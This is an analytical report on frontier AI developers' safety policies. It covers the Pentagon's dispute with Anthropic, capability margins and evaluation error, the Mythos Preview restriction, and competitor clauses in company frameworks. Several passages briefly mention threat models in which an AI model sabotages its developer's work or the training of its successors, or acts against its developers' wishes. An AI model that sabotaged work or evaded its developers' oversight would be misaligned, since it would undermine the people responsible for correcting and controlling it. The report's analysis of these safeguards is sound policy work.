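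The government relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second ruling did not overturn the first because they concerned different legal grounds. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

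The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic had objected to two uses, but the designation shut it out of the rest of the military's work, including tasks neither side had reason to dispute. A developer that considers only the value of the refused use could greatly underestimate what it will lose by refusing.

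Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions", Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A cautious developer sees the power to change a model after delivery as a safeguard, but to a military customer it means that a private company could disable a system during an operation. A government with this fear has reason to demand a copy on its own network, where the supplier cannot monitor or change it, which is the kind of deployment a cautious developer most wants to avoid.

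Whether Anthropic's refusal prevented either disputed use depends on who replaces it. If another supplier allows an equally good model to be used for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon can do everything it could have done with Claude, and Anthropic has lost the contract without reducing the risk. The refusal reduces those uses if the replacement is less capable, or if enough suppliers insist on the same limits. The size of the contract shows how much Anthropic stood to lose, but not how much of the work moved to rivals.

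### Where the refused use goes

Where customers go depends on which type of deployment a developer refuses. A company that wants no-log terms can get them from OpenAI for a comparable closed model, or use an older Claude model, so it has little reason to take on the work of running open weights. A customer whose data cannot leave an isolated machine has to use open weights or go without a model, unless another closed developer will install one there.

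The break-even rule for displacement still applies when customers split among several alternatives, but the developer has to add up the harm across those alternatives. In this invented example, 100 units of use would have caused 100 units of harm if the developer had offered its newest model under no-log terms.

| Where the use goes | Units of use | Harm per unit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's older model | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
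| A rival's comparable model, without logs | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Open weights | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Nowhere | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 110 |

The refusal raises total harm by 10%, and more than half of the resulting total comes from the fifth of use that moved to open weights. If half of that use had stopped instead of moving, total harm would have been 80, and the refusal would have reduced harm.

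The figure of 3 for open weights may be too high for most of these customers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no-log terms only to eligible organisations, and a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring can download an open model without signing a contract, so the refused customers are mostly honest. A hospital that switches to an open model is unlikely to use it to build weapons, but it loses the developer's protection against stolen passwords and agents that exceed their instructions, unless it builds its own safeguards.

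Developers have less reason to refuse contracts that bar them from keeping logs now that customers can hold the logs themselves. Most honest customers can accept this arrangement, and the developer can still refuse the few that won't. A developer has more reason to refuse to install a model on a customer's machines when the model is well ahead of the best open-weight models, because a thief who copied it could release capabilities that nobody can yet download. If the model is no better than one the customer could download, refusing to install it protects little, and the customer may end up using a model with no safeguards.

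## How much ground does a capability margin give up?

A capability margin means acting before tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, in case the developer has misjudged how dangerous the model is. A developer can make that mistake even if it keeps its weights closed and monitors every customer. At recent rates of progress, a developer with a sixfold margin loses nine or ten months if it holds the model back for the whole period. It may lose no time if it only switches on stronger safeguards early.

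### Why test scores need a margin

Tests that limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can use can understate what it could do for an attacker, who can use as many as they can pay for. The main results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* come from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes models easier to compare over time, but AISI acknowledges that it hides some of what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and it thinks recent models would do better still with more.

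A model's abilities can also grow after it is tested. After AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview, it received a later version that completed a simulated attack no model had managed before. Outsiders can also improve a model, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) left some headroom in case customers retrained it through the company's own service, or thieves improved a stolen copy, in the months after testing.

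These errors can be large. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate, so a sixfold margin would barely cover it and would leave almost nothing for later improvement. METR's tasks test software skills, but tests of dangerous skills also give imprecise estimates when they contain few tasks hard enough for the best models.

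The best-known numerical margin comes from the first version of Anthropic's safety policy (2023). The policy measured the margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a developer would need to train an equally able model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold buffer. It promised to repeat the tests every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that fell just short of the trigger in one round of tests could therefore be almost four times beyond it by the next, which left a factor of about 1.5 for errors in the tests.

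### Missed dangers and false alarms

A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Suppose that test results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on a model's true ability, and that two-thirds of them fall within a factor of two of it. The table compares a model exactly at the threshold with one that has a quarter of that ability.

| Margin | Chance of missing the model at the threshold | Chance of a false alarm for the weaker model |
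|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% |
| 2× | 16% | 16% |
| 4× | 2% | 50% |
| 6× | 0.5% | 72% |

Better tests reduce both errors. If two-thirds of results fell within a factor of 1.4 instead of two, a twofold margin would miss the dangerous model only 2% of the time and raise false alarms at the same rate. A developer that invests in testing can therefore use a narrower margin.

A company without field evidence may never find out that it missed a danger, so it has reason to accept more false alarms. But false alarms also do harm if they send users to a more dangerous rival.

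Anthropic's 2023 policy included a way to correct false alarms. If a model triggered a test, and the company then found that the model was not close to dangerous and the buffer was wider than sixfold, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This is sensible when the test was too strict, but it also lets a company under pressure to release decide whether its own alarm was false.

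### Converting a margin into time

If ability multiplies by g every year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. A margin of factor k lasts until g^t equals k, so

t = ln k / ln g

We can take k = 6 from Anthropic's 2023 policy. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and g = 9. With these values, the margin lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about 9.8 months.

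The calculation also works with doubling times, because a sixfold increase takes about 2.58 doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) estimates that task length doubles about every 3.6 months, so a sixfold increase would take about 9.3 months. AISI has made similar estimates for cyber tasks.

| Measure | Growth | Time to grow sixfold |
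|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (Anthropic's example) | 9× a year | 9.8 months |
| Length of mostly software tasks (METR, November 2026) | Doubles every 3.6 months | 9.3 months |
| Length of cyber tasks (AISI, February 2026) | Doubles every 4.7 months | 12.1 months |
| Length of cyber tasks (AISI, November 2025) | Doubles every 8 months | 20.7 months |

The first two results are close by coincidence. Six times as much effective compute does not necessarily let a model complete tasks six times as long, so a margin on one scale doesn't carry over to the other. AISI's February figure is also based on an 80% success rate, while METR's is based on 50%. AISI's figure leaves out Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted.

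The formula assumes steady growth, but growth has recently sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in effective compute sped up by the same factor from a rate of ninefold a year, a sixfold margin would last 4.9 months, with a range of 3.3 to 7.5 months. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

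With faster growth, a fixed margin delays the developer less but also leaves less time to prepare. To keep 9.8 months of warning at twice the pace, the developer would need a 36-fold margin.

It may be easier to estimate how long a margin lasts than how much of it remains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make the models' task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current doubling time. A developer might therefore know that its margin lasts about nine months without knowing whether half of that time has already passed.

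### What became of the sixfold buffer

Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024, about a year after introducing it, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also records that the tests in one domain were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed no more than minimal risk.

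The new policy replaced the numerical margin with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even after foreseeable improvements by outsiders. If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule adjusts to the quality of the evidence, because weak tests make it harder to show that a model is safe. But outsiders can no longer check a margin against a stated figure, and the company judges its own argument.

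Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic called six months acceptable for the time being, but would want the company to test each final model before release, instead of relying on a buffer and an earlier result, as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. The critic conceded that this would cost money, delay releases and encourage rushed tests. At the illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year, ability triples in six months, so a sixfold margin at one test would shrink to twofold by the next.

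Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2024 policy required these "ASL-3" safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers.

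OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google sets alert levels below its capability thresholds so that it has time to respond. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, Google released it with additional safeguards.

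By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it would have had to publish in some form if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer, though the EU's code of practice for AI developers still calls for a safety margin.

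### Holding a model back or adding safeguards early

These companies used their margins to decide when to strengthen safeguards, which delays a release only if the safeguards are not ready. None of them kept its model off the market for nine months.

Suppose a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months and a model has just reached the trigger. The developer will not go further without stronger safeguards. Without a margin, it would have continued for another 9.8 months, until the model reached the threshold. The delay the margin adds depends on when the safeguards are ready.

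| Safeguards ready | Pause without a margin | Pause with a margin | Delay the margin adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already | None | None | None |
| After 2 months | None | 2 months | 2 months |
| After 14 months | 4.2 months | 14 months | 9.8 months |

The added delay is at most the length of the margin or the time the safeguards take, whichever is shorter. A developer can therefore shorten the delay a wide margin causes by preparing safeguards before it needs them. Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it applied them to Claude Opus 4.

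Early safeguards also have drawbacks, because filters refuse some legitimate requests and stronger security slows down staff. But Anthropic's newer misuse filters add only about 1% to computing costs, while a delay of nine or ten months is longer than the four to eight months by which open models usually trailed closed ones in 2026. A developer that delayed every model that long could end up selling models weaker than those anyone could download.

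Under the strictest form of conservative assurance, a developer refuses ever to cross a fixed threshold, however good its safeguards. The developer loses more ground than the formula suggests, because the margin makes it stop 9.8 months sooner and the gap keeps growing as its rivals continue. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, rivals that were level with the developer when it stopped would have 81 times its effective compute two years later.

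### How long the Mythos Preview restriction lasted

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 gives some idea of what a developer can gain by holding back a model. Anthropic was reacting to hacking skills the model already had, so this was not a capability margin in the strict sense. But the same two questions apply to the time it gained: how soon others caught up, and what defenders did in the meantime.

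Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and it made the model available to software developers the next day, according to *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview but did not clearly match it. On the six longest cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time under the token limit. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second network attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

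OpenAI had chosen to sell its model with safeguards, which OpenAI (2026) described as its strongest to date, instead of withholding it. Anthropic did much the same when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Space Daily, *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public*, 2026), so it had kept this class of model from the public for nine weeks. At ninefold growth a year, nine weeks is a margin of about 1.5×, far below the sixfold buffer of 2023.

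The restriction gave longer protection against people who wanted such a model without enforceable safeguards. They had to either get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 or wait about five months for the open weights of GLM-5.3. It is unclear how much of that protection was due to Anthropic. A criminal could have had most of the same help within weeks if GPT-5.5's safeguards were weak. If they were strong, Anthropic could perhaps have released its own model with similar safeguards in April and lost little.

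### What defenders did with the time

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview from early April. Fixing the vulnerabilities they found was much slower than finding them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project using Anthropic's published figures.

| | Early September | 2 November |
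|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in its public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Recorded as fixed | 202 | 217 |

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the November ones. By the time GLM-5.3 gave everyone a comparable tool, the ledger listed fixes for fewer than 1% of the findings.

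That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because many of the findings were unconfirmed. Of the November entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of the rest to the software's maintainers, and the 217 recorded fixes equal about 4% of those reports. The ledger may also miss repairs that companies made to their own software without announcing them. Space Daily credits the Mythos family with helping to uncover 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone.

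Much of the delay came from checking the findings by hand. On 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and that it lacked the people to go faster. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, and launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

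This moved some of the work to people who may have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that Stenberg had examined 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

Garrity accepts that AI is valuable for finding vulnerabilities but thinks the results fall short of what Anthropic promised at launch. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that other security experts also see repair as the main bottleneck. A few hundred fixes could still matter a great deal if they closed the most dangerous vulnerabilities, but the totals don't show whether they did.

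A longer restriction would have helped only if defenders could have used the extra time. The ledger gained 15 recorded fixes between early September and early November. At that rate, another nine months would have added about 70.

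## How do developers' safety policies deal with less careful rivals?

Several AI companies' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Early clauses let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival behaved dangerously. In February 2026 Anthropic switched to planning a modest level of protection whatever happens and promising more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too. It has not promised to hold back in a close race with a careless rival.

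### Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a very narrow exception for rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary from the research organisation GovAI, quotes the footnote containing it. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. An ordinary competitor with poor misuse filters would not have qualified.

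The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by no longer requiring that the rival be malicious or that Anthropic need AI for defence. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

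OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival has a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

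OpenAI's conditions were stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which could apply before the rival's model existed and set no minimum relative to the rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and it can learn little about a rival's model or safeguards from outside. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, so later versions may set different conditions.

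Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if every relevant organisation provided similar protection. Meta's February 2025 framework had much the same effect as a competitor clause because of how it defined danger. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would arguably no longer uniquely enable it, and Meta could classify the model as less serious without announcing an exception.

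Anthropic replaced its 2024 clause before the situation that most worried it had occurred. The February and July 2026 versions of its policy both describe that situation, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, and state that it "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to acknowledge using its clause, so outsiders should find out if it did. A developer that applied a definition like Meta's would not have to tell anyone that a rival's release had changed the result.

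### Anthropic's argument for the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies changing that commitment as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful but each loses by being careful alone. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. In its view, if one developer pauses to add safeguards while the others continue without strong ones, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research.

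Anthropic's argument against pausing could well hold for a long pause. But Anthropic does not estimate how much safety research it would lose by pausing or how far ahead its rivals would get, and both depend heavily on the length of the pause. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that stops for two months falls behind by a factor of about 1.4, while one that stops for two years falls behind by a factor of 81. The argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a company could accept it and still promise a short one.

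### What Anthropic plans to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. For each of four capability thresholds, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
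|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons | Extend safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and warn policymakers about likely threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
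| AI has enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong case that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and check all critical AI development, and test alignment and safeguards | Make a strong case that state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

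For the thresholds on known weapons and sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself but does not guarantee this. The gap between the recommended standard and Anthropic's own commitment is much larger for automated AI research. The recommended security would be roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means protecting the weights from theft by hostile states. Anthropic plans research towards this level of security but has not promised to achieve it before it goes further. The recommended controls on insiders would apply even to a developer's chief executive.

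Anthropic sets out its detailed goals in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to report on its progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. The company had aimed to get better at finding ways round its misuse filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system, compared it with the bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) that it ran between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. This suggests that the plans can lead to real work. Better testing is also an easy kind of caution to keep up when rivals don't, because it does not require a company to turn away customers or delay a model.

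### The commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three further commitments, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and release for as long as necessary until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

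The delay can therefore last no longer than the lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs ten months to make a convincing safety case. It would wait about six months while its rivals caught up, and could then go ahead with four months of safety work unfinished. It might go ahead sooner, because its lead would stop being significant before it disappeared.

**If competitors have strong safety measures**, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own models until it does. This commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

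A single careless competitor prevents this commitment from applying. If there are five relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, there is only a 33% chance that all five are. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each one, so secrecy could prevent the commitment from applying even if all five were careful.

**A competitor has a better safeguard.** This can apply to any model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival uses a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost than the rival, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. Anthropic also need not copy a measure that would cost it much more than it costs the rival. Extra monitoring, for example, costs less for a company with spare computing power than for one that is already turning customers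 away for lack of it.

### A close race with careless rivals

Only the first two commitments can require a delay. Whether they do depends on how close the race is and how careful the rivals are.

| | Every relevant rival is careful | At least one is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay if necessary | Delay if necessary, while the lead lasts |
| The race is close, or Anthropic is behind | Delay if necessary to match the rivals | No commitment to delay |

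In a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic would still have to carry out its own plans, publish its risk assessments and try to copy affordable improvements. It also promises to "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. It added this promise in April 2026, describing it mostly as a clarification. Promising to consider a pause is much weaker than committing to one, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether Anthropic had considered it.

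In arguing for rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic describes a careful developer stopping while developers with weak safeguards carry on, and calls this likely enough to prepare for. Its commitments to delay therefore don't cover the case that led Anthropic to write them.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. The new policy starts from a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. If Anthropic knows too little about its competitors, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones in place. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information, so the starting level may matter more than the exceptions.

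### Rules for arguments about marginal risk

Anthropic may still decide to go ahead on the grounds that its systems impose relatively little risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of this argument depends on the word "unavoidably", which implies that rivals' behaviour is fixed, even though Anthropic hopes to influence that behaviour through its example and its political work.

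Its policy requires more openness than the old clause did. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its decision
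- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy cannot approve the report without the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors, the Trust generally elects the majority of the board. The value of this check depends partly on who can override the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from an earlier version of the document that the founders and employees together can do so.

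The requirement applies only when Anthropic considers the industry's risk high. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes rests on eight main claims about Anthropic's own models, threats and safeguards, including that Anthropic expects little harm from the faults it knows about. This argument concerns absolute risk and can be made without mentioning competitors.

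### Did Anthropic break a promise to pause?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop unilaterally if necessary. The 2026 rewrite dropped that wording.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause alone. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but defends the decision. He argues that under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to add very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave the company a reason not to make that finding. He adds that some of the protection the most capable models might need,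 such as the highest level on RAND's security scale, was not yet possible for any company, and that political support for slowing AI down had been much weaker than the policies' designers hoped. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his interest in the company is personal as well as professional.

Critics reply that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on this, including when choosing where to work. They expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise that gave the tests their purpose. They argue that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it becomes hard to keep is not a commitment.

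Anthropic's defenders can point out that the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. Karnofsky had also openly discussed such exceptions in earlier writing about safety commitments. Williams and Freund agree that the clause made every commitment conditional in principle, but they think Anthropic let people go on believing the promise was binding.

The clause is only a partial answer to the critics, though. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected to face this problem later, and it did not name a rival that already met the condition. Someone who read the footnote in 2024 would have known that Anthropic might respond to a reckless competitor, but not that it would drop the promise before one appeared.

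### GovAI researchers' mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy but came to see it more favourably. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed it when necessary, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered more transparency. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

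They also approve of the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. They note that the rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and weakened only its commitments about future ones. That matters for judging the immediate effect, but the weakened commitments concerned the most dangerous models.

Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, doing so would have damaged its reputation and perhaps led regulators to intervene. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have persuaded others to act. They doubt that people would react as strongly if Anthropic admitted in a report that the risk was too high and went ahead anyway.

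Williams and Freund also fear that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own safety commitments without offering the new reports in return. By the time they wrote, 11 others had adopted similar policies, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. They think Anthropic could have promised more by itself without sacrificing much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. If the problem really is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

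Their remaining criticism is that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to keep secret. Since then, Anthropic has allowed somewhat more outside scrutiny. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The evaluator METR examined part of the August report with access to private data, and published its disagreements with the company. But in July Anthropic also narrowed its promise to show employees the full text of its risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information.

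### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress. Anthropic relied on the second condition.

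To count the threshold as met, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI improving twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the difference, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

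Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports how Anthropic's account changed in just over two weeks. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, explaining that it had relied on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on what it had seen from its current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain.

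It makes sense to count expectations. A test can show that a model is better than the last one only after it is built, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and that Anthropic would not let METR publish some of its forecasts.

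METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that figure but did not show readers how close it was to 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. METR cautions that much of the private evidence allowed several interpretations and left both sides very uncertain.

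The declaration gives Karnofsky's argument about incentives some support. Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold when doing so did not force it to stop, and it might have been less willing to announce this under a policy that required stopping. But the announcement also committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the 2025 policy. That policy would have required an affirmative case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level, and it set a lower threshold, a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make such a case.

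### Which competitor commitment applies?

Zinner writes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it declared the threshold met, and that it promised further reports. Its plans for automated AI research should now apply, including the security research and the comprehensive logs of AI development. Appendix A determines whether Anthropic must also delay anything, and the policy's text suggests that it may not have to.

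Both commitments to delay concern highly capable models, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 is not one. But the commitment that applies when Anthropic leads also covers models that it will "imminently develop", and a company that expects its next models to double the pace of progress may be close to developing a highly capable model. Anthropic has not defined "imminently", so it has considerable freedom to decide when the commitment begins.

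Anthropic would then need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. This would be hard to show because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview so soon. Anthropic's statements to investors also suggest a close race. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's main plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

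Anthropic's commitment to delay when rivals are careful would be at least as hard to trigger. Anthropic would need strong evidence that all the relevant competitors could make a convincing safety case, and AI companies cannot yet make a full one. Most likely, Anthropic will be in a close race with at least one rival whose safety it cannot verify, and will have no commitment to delay.

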